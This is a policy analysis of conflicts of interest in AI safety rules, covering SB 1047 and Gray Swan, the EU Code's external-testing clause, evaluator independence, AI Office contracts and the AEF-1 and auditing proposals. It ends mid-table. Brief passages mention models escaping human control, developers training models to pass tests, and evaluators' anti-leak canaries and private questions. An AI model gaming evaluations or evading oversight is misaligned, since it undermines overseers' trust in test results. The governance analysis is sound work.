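The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is the center's lobbying arm; Encode Justice, a youth campaign on AI; and Economic Security California Action. The blog Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, reported that the third sponsor belongs to a progressive group that came up with the bill's plan for a public computing cluster.

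### The accusation and the replies

Gorrell (2024) made the accusation in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, an article for the online publication Pirate Wires. One copy is dated 19 June, which must be wrong because Gorrell mentions testimony that Hendrycks gave on 2 July. The date was probably meant to be 19 July. Gorrell also writes that Gray Swan launched publicly on the Tuesday just before the article came out, which would then be 16 July.

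Gorrell claimed that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, had described a smaller role on a podcast in May. Wiener had already announced that he wanted a bill of this kind when he asked the sponsors to help flesh it out. Calvin said they gave technical advice, but Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. In *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, Goldman (2024) later credited Hendrycks with "a big role in drafting" the bill. None of these accounts identifies a clause that Hendrycks wrote, but he was clearly close to the text, and he defended it in public and before a legislative committee.

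According to Gorrell, Hendrycks could profit because the bill would create a market for compliance services just as his company began selling safety tools. He could also gain power over the industry if those tools became the accepted way to show that a model was safe. Gray Swan already had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government to measure safeguards and offensive cyber abilities. Gorrell thought this might help the company gain a similar position in Britain.

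Hendrycks replied that the bill called for "PWC type audits", referring to the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Such an audit checks whether a company did what it said it would do, not whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan had no plan to offer the audits and that he, as an adviser, had no part in that work. Gorrell was unconvinced because Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as co-founder and chief strategy advisor, and because an accounting firm would need data that a tool like Gray Swan's Shade would have to collect first.

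In a statement on 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on SB 1047, was not a compliance auditor and would not become one, and did not depend on the bill for its business. It said Hendrycks would divest his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

### Who added the audit clause

The published versions of the bill suggest that a legislative committee added the audit mandate. The accusation would be much stronger if the Action Fund had added it.

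Early versions of SB 1047 did not require outside audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an earlier text of the bill, describes a process for accrediting third parties to certify that developers were following good practice. The April 2024 text (California Legislature, *SB 1047*, 2024) described this accreditation as optional and directed developers to conduct audits "including through third parties as appropriate", so a developer could have decided that no outside audit was appropriate.

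The mandate appeared on 18 June in amendments proposed by the Assembly's privacy committee. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The committee's analysis presents the requirement as the committee's own change to an optional scheme. Wiener accepted the amendments at that day's hearing, which is recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

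The sponsors could still have suggested the change in private. The committee's analysis reports their explanation of a different clause, so its staff knew at least some of their views. But the committee seems to have favoured audits independently of the sponsors. In July 2025 it proposed annual third-party audits for Wiener's next AI bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Action Fund did not sponsor that bill.

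| Version of SB 1047 | Outside audit | Who could perform it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | "As appropriate" | Anyone the developer chose; accreditation optional |
| Committee amendments, June 2024 | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Auditors accredited by a new state agency |
| Final bill, August 2024 | Every year, from 2026 | Auditors who follow "best practices for auditors" and state regulations |

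By August, the bill no longer included accreditation. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that an existing state agency would write binding rules to protect the integrity and independence of audits, instead of the guidance offered in the previous version. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important in a report would face civil penalties. If anything, these changes placed more demands on auditors. The earlier start date would have brought them business two years sooner, but it favoured no particular firm.

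The audit clauses also had no requirement like the five-model rule in the earlier hypothetical. They didn't require auditors to own a set of tests or have experience attacking models, either of which might have favored Gray Swan.

A phrase elsewhere in the bill was closer to Gray Swan's kind of work. The version in print in June would have required developers to describe how their testing accounted for changes that "third-party experts" made to a model to bring out its hazardous abilities. That would have given developers a reason to hire outsiders skilled at making models misbehave. It also had a sound safety reason, since a criminal who stole a model could make the same changes. The final bill kept the duty to assess such changes but dropped the reference to experts.

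### Auditing a developer and selling it tools

Hendrycks's comparison with an accounting firm fits the bill's final text fairly well. That text required the auditor to report on the steps a developer had taken to comply, any failures found, and the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had real authority. An accounting firm could do much of this by reading documents and interviewing people.

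But he drew the distinction too sharply. The audit covered all of the developer's main duties, including taking reasonable care over safeguards. An auditor probably couldn't decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care without forming some view on whether its tests were any good. For that part of the audit, an accounting firm would probably have needed help from people with skills like Gray Swan's.

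Gray Swan could also have become an auditor. Shade was a product and couldn't sign an audit report, but the audit clause didn't stop the company from hiring auditors and offering audits. The state's independence rules, once written, might have prevented it from auditing its own customers. By promising to stay out of auditing, Gray Swan therefore gave up a real opportunity, though nobody could have enforced the promise.

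Gorrell had a better argument about selling tools, which is a different business from auditing. A developer could buy Shade, use it to test a model, keep the results and fix the problems it found. An accounting firm could then check that the developer had run the tests its protocol called for. Gray Swan would have made money from the bill without auditing anyone. This was possible even under the April version, which made developers test their models but left outside audits to their discretion. Gray Swan said it did not design its products to satisfy the auditing requirements, but that doesn't really answer the argument, because a developer could still use them to meet its testing duties.

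The bill would probably not have brought Gray Swan much extra business, at least in the first few years. It applied to a handful of rich companies, and the privacy committee thought its risk assessments broadly matched what those companies already claimed to do. The bill did not require companies to use auditing tools, although Goldman summarized the critics as saying it would. Companies could also build their own tools or buy them from one of Gray Swan's competitors. Still, a legal duty to test would have made it harder for developers to cut their testing budgets, which would have helped every seller of testing tools somewhat.

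Gray Swan's current business, attacking models to test their safeguards, doesn't break its 2024 promise because that work is evaluation, not auditing. If a future law requires outside model evaluations instead of audits, Gray Swan will be an obvious candidate to supply them, and the promise won't cover that work.

### What divestment fixed

Once Hendrycks had no shares, he could no longer profit from a rise in Gray Swan's value. Giving up the shares was a stronger remedy than disclosing them to legislators, which would have left his stake in place.

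The divestment came late, however. By 25 July the Action Fund had been advising on the bill for months, and the audit mandate was already in it. If the stake had influenced that advice, giving it up afterwards would not have changed the clauses. Gray Swan's statement also omits who would receive the shares and at what price. A buyer who expected the bill to pass might have paid more for them, giving the seller some of the gain in advance. This problem doesn't arise if he gave them away or returned them to the company for nothing.

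Hendrycks's Gray Swan shares may not have been worth much. Astral Codex Ten first reported that he had given away about $20 million in AI company equity, then corrected this in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down.

He still had ties to Gray Swan as an unpaid adviser, and the company looked forward to his "continued contributions to our products and services". He could still want a company he had founded to succeed, and hear about its plans while he campaigned for a law that affected its customers. The statement did not rule out his taking shares again later. He could have made a cleaner break by leaving Gray Swan or by staying out of the Action Fund's work on testing and audits. Either choice would have deprived one of the organizations of scarce expertise, since few people understood both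 the law and the technology.

Hendrycks has similar arrangements with other companies. In November 2024 he became a $12-a-year adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for training models. He was already advising xAI for $1 a year, and said he held no equity in either company. He had worked with Scale AI on evaluating models over the previous year, which overlapped with the campaign for the bill, and xAI, an AI developer, supported the bill. A conflict-of-interest rule that covered only shares would miss both relationships. But Hendrycks took almost no pay and turned down millions in equity, so he probably didn't help write the bill to make money, and the accusation looks weaker as a result.

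### Why it took a journalist

Gray Swan operated in secret until its launch, so outsiders had little chance to notice the overlap while Wiener and the sponsors were drafting the bill. The committee's analysis listed the sponsoring organizations but not what the people who ran them owned. Hendrycks didn't accept that he had a conflict and at first defended the arrangement, but he agreed to divest within about a week of the article. The company's reference to appearances suggests that the criticism persuaded him to sell, though he may have intended to anyway.

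The bill would have barred members of its proposed oversight body, the Board of Frontier Models, from holding a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. It had no similar rule for the people who helped write the bill. Even the board's rule might have allowed members to own shares in a company that only sold testing tools, since such a company would not obviously count as regulated.

Relying on the press also makes the outcome depend on whom journalists choose to investigate. Astral Codex Ten quoted a complaint about Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had written an influential article against the bill without mentioning the billion-dollar AI start-up she had founded. The start-up was backed by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom later named Li as an adviser on AI policy.

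The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it was not based on enough evidence about how AI systems were developing. If Hendrycks had kept his shares, he could therefore have profited from SB 1047 only by selling them while buyers still expected it to become law.

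## The external evaluation requirement in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, obliges companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives these companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code agree, under its Safety and Security chapter, to have outsiders test their models.

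Signing the Code is voluntary. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. A developer that refuses to sign must satisfy the Commission's AI Office in another way.

The Act does not clearly require external testing. Article 55 obliges developers to evaluate their models, and recital 114, one of the Act's explanatory passages, mentions "internal or independent external testing". A developer could reasonably conclude that it may do all the testing itself. The Code rules out that reading for companies that sign it, so the requirement comes more from its drafters than from the legislators.

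### Who held the pen

The Commission appointed nine people to lead the drafting of the chapter, in three working groups:

- Matthias Samwald chaired Working Group 2, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs;
- Yoshua Bengio chaired Working Group 3, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar;
- Marietje Schaake chaired Working Group 4, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

They worked on it for nine months. In a closing statement, they describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

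About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and in workshops for developers, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They could argue for a clause, but the chairs decided whether to include it. An evaluator that took part this way therefore had less influence over the Code than the Action Fund had over SB 1047, whose sponsors worked directly with the senator's staff.

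Evaluators had contact with the AI Office in these months. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the Office held workshops on 13 December 2024 and 28 April 2025, and participants could join its Network of Evaluators. The first was six days before the second draft came out, and the other was between the third draft and the final text. The dates don't show that anyone at the workshops discussed the external-testing clause.

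The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes safety guidance for developers, publicly supported the clause. Its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the requirement because outsiders would bring a wider range of expertise and make the results easier to trust. This comment is evidence that the organization supported the clause, not that it helped write it.

Some of the drafters also had professional ties to evaluators. One vice-chair helped write the Oxford memo on who should build AI tests, alongside staff of Apollo Research and SecureBio, and three of the nine later helped write a 2026 paper on auditing AI developers. Co-writing a paper doesn't give a drafter a financial stake in an evaluator, but it does mean the drafters knew the evaluators' views well. The Commission called the drafters independent, but a drafter can be independent of developers and still be close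 to evaluators. Outsiders would need each drafter's declaration of interests to judge both relationships.

The drafters' other recommendations count against the idea that they wanted to create work for evaluators. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The drafters had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies, but in their closing statement they warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to narrow the rules to the most advanced models. Leaving the threshold alone would have created far more compulsory tests. The drafters also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, which would give the regulator more in-house expertise and less reason to rely on contractors.

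### How the clause changed

The first draft, published on 14 November 2024, called for "sufficient independent expert testing". That was firmer than the Seoul commitments, but a developer could still argue that a small exercise was sufficient. Provisions on who should evaluate models, and with what resources, became Measure 16 in the second draft (19 December 2024), Measure II.4.11 in the third (March 2025), and Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 in the final text.

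The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also changed how the AI Office would check compliance. It replaced key performance indicators, or numerical targets, with stronger reporting duties. As a result, the final text sets no target for the number of outside tests a model needs. A developer must explain to the AI Office which evaluators it chose and why, what access they received, and whether their findings influenced its decision to release the model.

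Developers objected to compulsory external testing mainly because of its cost, the security risk and the shortage of qualified assessors. The cost includes staff time spent supervising the outside testers, and a longer test can delay a launch. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) accepted that deeper access creates security risks for developers, but argued that evaluators still needed to go beyond black-box testing and set out technical safeguards for doing so remotely. Tlaie later helped write the proposal for three levels of access, which continued the argument for deeper access after the Code was finished.

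Assessors were in short supply. That can be an argument against holding up a launch while a developer looks for an evaluator, but also an argument for creating steady demand so that the field grows.

| Issue | What the final text gives developers | What it gives evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to test externally | Two exemptions | A default duty, on top of internal testing |
| Cost and delay | No new external test for a model as safe as an earlier one; possible AI Office help for small firms | Adequate time, computing power and engineering support |
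| Security | Confidentiality agreements, security rules for evaluators, and protective measures around deeper access | Access, where appropriate, to a model's internals, reasoning and least restricted version |
| Shortage of assessors | Permission to proceed after an unsuccessful search | A duty on developers to search early and explain a failure to the AI Office |

The evaluators prevailed on the main question of whether developers should have to bring in outsiders. Developers gained most on the exceptions. The table can't show who persuaded the drafters of each point, because a sensible drafter might have added a confidentiality rule unprompted.

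### Two ways to avoid an external test

A developer needs no external evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It has to show that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant short tests, ignoring negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk. It also has to show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and knows of no other change that would materially raise the risk. It must do this separately for each systemic risk, so a model might need an external test for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

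This exemption saves money on minor updates with little loss of safety, provided that the short tests can distinguish between the models. If two models get nearly every question right, their scores may be equal even though one is considerably more capable. The chapter reduces this problem by requiring up-to-date tests and a safety margin for measurement errors.

The choice of reference model is a weaker point. A developer can use any model that reached the market before the chapter's publication, even one no outsider has tested, as long as it knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A newer model that was exempt from external testing under the other exemption can also become a reference once the developer completes its own assessment and the AI Office receives the report. A developer could then release a series of models of similar ability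 without an external evaluation of any of them. It couldn't do this with a model clearly more capable than its predecessors, for which external testing matters most.

The other exemption covers a developer that can't appoint a qualified evaluator "despite using early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must also promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the developer may release the model, but it must treat the missing evaluation as a source of extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

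The chapter separately treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that held a call for evaluators open for 20 business days and then ran a test of the same length would need 40 business days, or eight weeks, plus time to negotiate a contract. A developer that starts looking when its model is nearly ready is therefore too late to follow both figures. The word "early" should rule out a last-minute search, if the AI Office insists on it.

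A search can also fail because the developer offers poor terms. If a test costs an evaluator €400,000 (an invented figure) and the developer offers €100,000, or demands the right to approve the report, a public call might attract no acceptable candidate even though several organizations could do the work. The chapter doesn't set a minimum fee. The developer has to justify the failure to the AI Office, which could ask to see the terms, but the public might not learn what they were.

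Without this exemption, though, a handful of qualified evaluators could delay any launch and charge almost any price. The drafters reduced the evaluators' bargaining power to prevent that, which suggests they weren't writing the clause to enrich evaluators.

### Does the qualification rule favour established evaluators?

Appendix 3.4 gives three "indicative qualifications" for members of an evaluation team. The first is a doctorate, recognized publications or equivalent experience. The second is having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used. The third is three years' work in a relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is too new for that. The list applies to a developer's own testers as well as outsiders.

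The second item describes work that established evaluators have done, such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and METR's method for measuring time horizons. But the three items are joined by "or", so a biologist with three years of relevant work can qualify without having published a test. The word "indicative" also leaves room for other evidence. These criteria are much looser than the invented five-model rule, and they look like an ordinary attempt to describe competence.

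Appendix 3.5 sets a stricter condition for external evaluators only. They must have significant expertise in the risk and be "experienced in conducting model evaluations", with no alternative to the experience requirement. A new company could meet it by hiring people who had tested models elsewhere, but a team of excellent biologists who had never done so might fail. The drafters could have let such a team qualify by passing a practical examination.

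Developers are the first to apply these rules, because they choose the evaluator and then explain the choice to the AI Office. A vague qualification requirement helps developers at least as much as it helps established evaluators, because a company that wants a lenient tester has more room to argue that the tester is experienced. METR or Apollo might gain more from a precise rule that a weak competitor couldn't meet.

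The Code also protects evaluators' freedom to report more than OpenAI's 2025 contracts did. Developers must give the AI Office any available reports from external evaluators, subject to confidentiality obligations and on terms that let the evaluators control publication. Developers may not store or analyse an evaluator's test runs without express permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the test. These protections help any evaluator that gets the job, well known or not.

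### What counts as independent

Under the chapter's glossary, an "independent external" evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its affiliates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. Contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies can help ensure this.

The resources a developer must provide for a required test probably don't count as "operational" dependence. An evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer supplies it, and Appendix 3.5 obliges the developer to provide access, information, time and computing power. A literal reading of "operational" would disqualify almost every evaluator, including any that followed the appendix, but the chapter's recitals call for readings that serve its purpose.

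Free computing beyond the test, which METR accepts from developers, is harder to judge. One way is to ask whether the evaluator could carry on without it. Suppose an evaluator spends €4 million a year and gets free computing that would otherwise cost it €200,000. Losing the free computing would raise its costs by 5%, which it could probably absorb. If the computing were worth €2 million, the evaluator would be financially dependent on the developer even though the developer had never sent it money. The chapter sets no threshold, so both the developer and the AI Office would have to judge where dependence begins.

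The Code also lets developers appoint a different evaluator for each new model. An evaluator that relies on being invited back can probably still meet the definition for its current test, so the definition does little to reduce the pressure to soften findings.

Large companies may find the financial condition easier to meet than nonprofits do. A contract with Anthropic could be such a small share of Accenture's revenue that Accenture would be financially independent in the ordinary sense. But its joint business group with Anthropic might still count as operational dependence, or give it a reason to evaluate Anthropic leniently. A small nonprofit whose only business with Anthropic is one modest grant could fail the financial condition.

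The definition also applies to each developer separately. An evaluator that received a fifth of its income from each of five developers might not depend on any one of them, but it would depend entirely on the industry and would have reason to avoid a reputation for harshness. The definition covers only ties to developers, so an evaluator that helped write the testing rules can still be "independent external" under the Code.

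### Evaluators that the Commission appoints

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission a stronger power: it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules and entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

| | Evaluator under the Code | Expert appointed by the Commission |
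|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The developer | The Commission |
| Ties that matter | Dependence on the tested developer or its affiliates | Shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any developer over at least the past 12 months |
| Access | What is adequate for the test, arranged with the developer | What the Commission's decision specifies, up to an employee's level or beyond |
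| Records of the test | The developer needs the evaluator's permission to store or analyse them | The Commission can make the developer turn off logging |
| If the developer objects to the evaluator | It can choose another | It can send the Commission reasoned objections |

The regulation fills some of the gaps in the Code's definition by counting contracts with other developers and shared resources, which might include free computing. Each expert must also declare their interests. But the Commission only has to take these ties into account, so it may still appoint an expert who has them. A strict ban might leave it with very few people to choose from.

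These experts have much less reason to fear offending a developer, because the developer can't drop them and must provide, within a set time, the access that the Commission orders. But a developer can point to evidence that an expert isn't independent, and the Commission can end the appointment if the evidence is clear. This protects developers from an expert who works for a competitor, but it also lets them challenge one whose findings they fear.

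The Commission can recruit evaluators through an open call, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the Act's Scientific Panel. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the panel has 60 members who serve two-year terms. Evaluations under Article 92 check compliance or investigate particular risks. They don't replace the external test that the Code requires before each new model's release, so developers still choose who performs most of the testing.

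### Who signed, and what the public can see

The Code had 29 signatories by February 2026, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so its duties come from the Act alone.

Signatories send the AI Office a "Model Report" on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it. The report covers their choice of external evaluators or their reasons for having none. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Developers can remove commercially sensitive material from that summary, so outsiders must rely mostly on what developers and evaluators choose to publish. The evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have named are mostly established organizations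 such as METR, and their lists don't show whether either company turned down newer applicants.

Practice initially lagged behind the Code. External evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, far less than the 20 business days the Code gives as an example. That figure isn't a fixed minimum, and the AI Office couldn't yet enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, but a developer would need a good explanation for such a large departure.

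The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the appendices with the practices of eight developers, including non-signatories such as Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its first formal requests for information to developers covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The Commission hasn't named the recipients of the safety questions. A request is an early step in an investigation and doesn't mean that the recipient broke the rules.

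METR has meanwhile helped developers interpret the Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy, based mainly on the Safety and Security chapter, that any company can copy for free. By November, METR had revised it to draw on California's SB 53 as well, and the revision included a section on independent external assessors. METR warns that the sample may not fully satisfy the Code, but a company that adopts it would still be using METR's interpretation of a rule under which METR could be its evaluator. METR gains standing from this, as it did from its earlier template for safety policies.

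### Asking evaluators who should qualify

The Code's vague wording left the AI Office to decide what "qualified" and "independent" should mean. In June 2026 it invited experts to an online workshop on both questions, tentatively planned for 15 July. It would select participants for their experience running high-quality model evaluations, their influential work on governance, or both. Members of its Network of Evaluators who focused on the subject only had to state their membership.

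The likely participants therefore included organizations whose business would depend on the rules. They have useful experience, but they also have reason to recommend qualifications they already hold. A specialist nonprofit might argue on safety grounds for a strict ban on other business with developers, while a large consultancy might argue on the same grounds for detailed security certificates that small nonprofits would struggle to afford.

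One safeguard was that participants were to advise while the AI Office kept the final decision. Applicants could also qualify through governance work alone, so the workshop could include people who didn't sell tests. The AI Office has since published a workshop report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The report doesn't bind developers, but officials can draw on it when they judge a company's choice of evaluator.

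The AI Office has also sought advice on embedded evaluations through the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a separate workshop. The glossary's definition of independence will be hard to apply to these evaluations because an embedded evaluator relies on the company's staff, systems and permission from day to day.

### The AI Office's contracts

Evaluators can also earn money from the regulator. In May 2025, while the Code's authors were still drafting, the Commission opened a tender worth €9 million for help in assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks:

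- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

The sixth lot covers software and computing infrastructure for testing models that act with tools. In the other five, contractors model how the harm might occur, build tests that stay private to the Commission, adapt existing public tests, and brief officials on new developments. They may also attack a model's safeguards or study how much the model helps people perform a dangerous task.

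FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the group that won the first lot. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and its subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp (FAR.AI staff, 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the lot for harmful manipulation. METR's contract to advise the AI Office concerns loss of control, the subject of another lot.

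SecureBio will bring existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's assessment framework and build new ones where there are gaps (SecureBio, 2026). This could also strengthen its position under the Code, because a "widely used" test is one of the indicative qualifications for an evaluator, and adoption by the regulator is likely to make a test more widely used. That would be a side effect of the contract, not evidence that SecureBio influenced the qualification clause.

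SecureBio also evaluates models for Anthropic, so its clients include both a developer and that developer's regulator. Before appointing SecureBio to evaluate a model under Article 92, the Commission would have to weigh SecureBio's recent contract with Anthropic, even if the model belonged to another company. The same problem will arise with many capable contractors, because evaluators gain their expertise largely by testing developers' models.

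The sums are modest. If the lots were equal, each would be worth €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over three years, and six organizations would share the first. Most contractors probably gain more from working closely with the regulator than from the fees.

Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the contract for sociotechnical risks with partners that include the Dutch research organization TNO and academics at Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis says the project builds on its earlier work "supporting" the AI Office in preparing the Code. So at least one winner had taken part in the process that produced the Code. That support could mean anything from organizing meetings to analysing comments, and it doesn't establish that Technopolis wrote or suggested a clause. Organizations can also take part through their staff, so a full check for overlap would have to compare the nine drafters' employers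 with every contractor and subcontractor.

EU procurement rules cover only part of this problem. Under the EU's Financial Regulation, the Commission must reject a bidder that helped prepare the tender documents if this distorts competition and no milder remedy would work. The rule is meant to stop companies from writing specifications that only they can meet. Technopolis describes work on the Code, not on the tender, so that work wouldn't exclude it under the rule. The Code also didn't create the contracts, since the Commission's power to evaluate models comes from the Act. But a company that has helped with a regulation may know what officials want before its competitors do, and the rule doesn't remove that advantage.

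## Evaluators writing the standards for evaluators

Some evaluators had already written their own standard by the time EU officials asked evaluators what "qualified" and "independent" should mean. Eight organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025: METR, SecureBio, Transluce, AVERI, RAND, Princeton University's HAL group, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. In its launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce described the forum as a network of leading independent evaluators working in the public interest and promised a new standard for independent evaluations, which the forum called AEF-1. The standard's lead author, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, was previously acting director of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

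AEF-1 would apply to the evaluators that wrote it. Demanding rules would take them effort and perhaps money to follow, which is some protection against self-serving drafting. But the same rules could give them an advantage if developers or regulators later refused to deal with evaluators that didn't comply.

### What AEF-1 asks for

SecureBio helped develop AEF-1, has adopted it, and has published an account of how it applies the standard. SecureBio needs something from both its own staff and the developer under each of the account's five headings.

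| Heading | What SecureBio needs from the developer | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Versions close to the one the public will get, and versions without safety filters or safety training | Discloses which versions it tested and states publicly if its access was insufficient |
| Conflicts of interest | No payment that depends on the results, and no control over the work | Discloses payment, or the lack of it, and other conflicts |
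| Autonomy | Freedom to choose methods and write the report | Shows the developer the report before publication |
| Methods and results | Room to describe the conditions of the test | Publishes the tests, settings, results and time available |
| Sensitive information | No redactions that hide poor performance | Withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, and indicates whether this affects the conclusions |

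AEF-1 can't force a developer to cooperate. If a developer refuses to supply a version without safety filters, SecureBio can only report that its access fell short. Saying so publicly penalizes the developer, because it gives customers and regulators a reason to discount the result, but the evaluator may also lose its next invitation.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' trade body, says in its guidance that companies may use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm internal findings or add expertise. This leaves the developer to decide whether an outside test happens. AEF-1, by contrast, covers what the evaluator should insist on when one does.

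AEF-1 evidently lets evaluators charge the developers they test, since SecureBio has adopted it and asks some companies to cover its costs. METR accepts no money from developers. A ban on payment would have suited METR but forced SecureBio to replace some of its income, so a standard both could support was likely to require only disclosure.

The rule against payment that depends on results stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still pay in full for a harsh report and hire someone else to test the next model. The evaluator's income over several years would then depend on its results, even though no single contract did.

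The standard has a firmer rule about shares. Anyone who holds direct equity in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does, should stay out of the evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends this rule as a model. The rule matters because the field recruits from developers, and former employees may still own shares. It wouldn't have applied to Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan, which sold tools to developers and was not under evaluation. It also doesn't cover an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer next year.

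SecureBio's terms on publication conflict with OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing. An evaluator that had signed such a contract could control its report only as long as OpenAI chose not to interfere. Disclosing redactions helps only to a limited extent. Readers of METR's study of Anthropic's research knew that evidence was missing but still couldn't check the conclusion.

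SecureBio adds its own safeguards against leaks and against developers that might train on its tests. It keeps some questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the rest. It plants distinctive strings of text in its tests so that it can notice leaks. It gives developers only summary scores, which makes it harder for them to improve a model on particular questions. It also publishes its own report alongside the company's when disclosure is appropriate, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so that nobody has to rely on the developer's summary.

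METR contributed to AEF-1, but that does not show that it adopted the standard. Even when an evaluator adopts a standard, an outsider may not have checked its work. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator cannot credibly certify its own staff, methods or status. Readers can compare SecureBio's reports with its promises, but they can't observe its negotiations for access.

Unlike the hypothetical five-model rule, SecureBio's commitments set no minimum record, staff or budget, so a newcomer could adopt them immediately. It might struggle to keep them, though, because a company seeking its first contract probably lacks the reputation that lets METR and SecureBio insist on publishing. If a regulator required evaluators to follow AEF-1, it would also need to require developers to accept those terms from every evaluator.

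### Four levels of assurance

AEF-1 deals with individual evaluations, while *Frontier AI Auditing*, published a month later, proposes an entire auditing industry. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, was once OpenAI's policy chief and now runs AVERI, where four of his 47 co-authors also work. Three others work for METR and two each for Apollo Research, the nonprofit SaferAI and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI. One works for Transluce and one for the product-testing company UL Solutions.

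Under the paper's disclaimer, only Brundage is responsible for every claim, and authorship doesn't imply endorsement by an author's employer. The paper therefore isn't METR's policy just because three METR employees are authors. But the disclaimer doesn't change the fact that 11 of the 48 authors work for those six outside organizations, all of which could benefit from a larger market for audits.

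The paper begins from a problem with testing one model at a time. A test can be right about the model and still give the wrong idea of how risky the company is, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". They describe four ways of making it:

- the auditor clears the public product while a riskier internal version goes unexamined;
- the company changes a filter or adds a software tool after the audit;
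- components that are safe separately become dangerous in combination;
- the public service is secure but the stored weights are easy to steal.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They grade audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), according to how much the auditor still has to take on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the audit is meant to detect | Feasibility in January 2026 |
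|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning and some internal information | Some errors about one system | Pilots completed |
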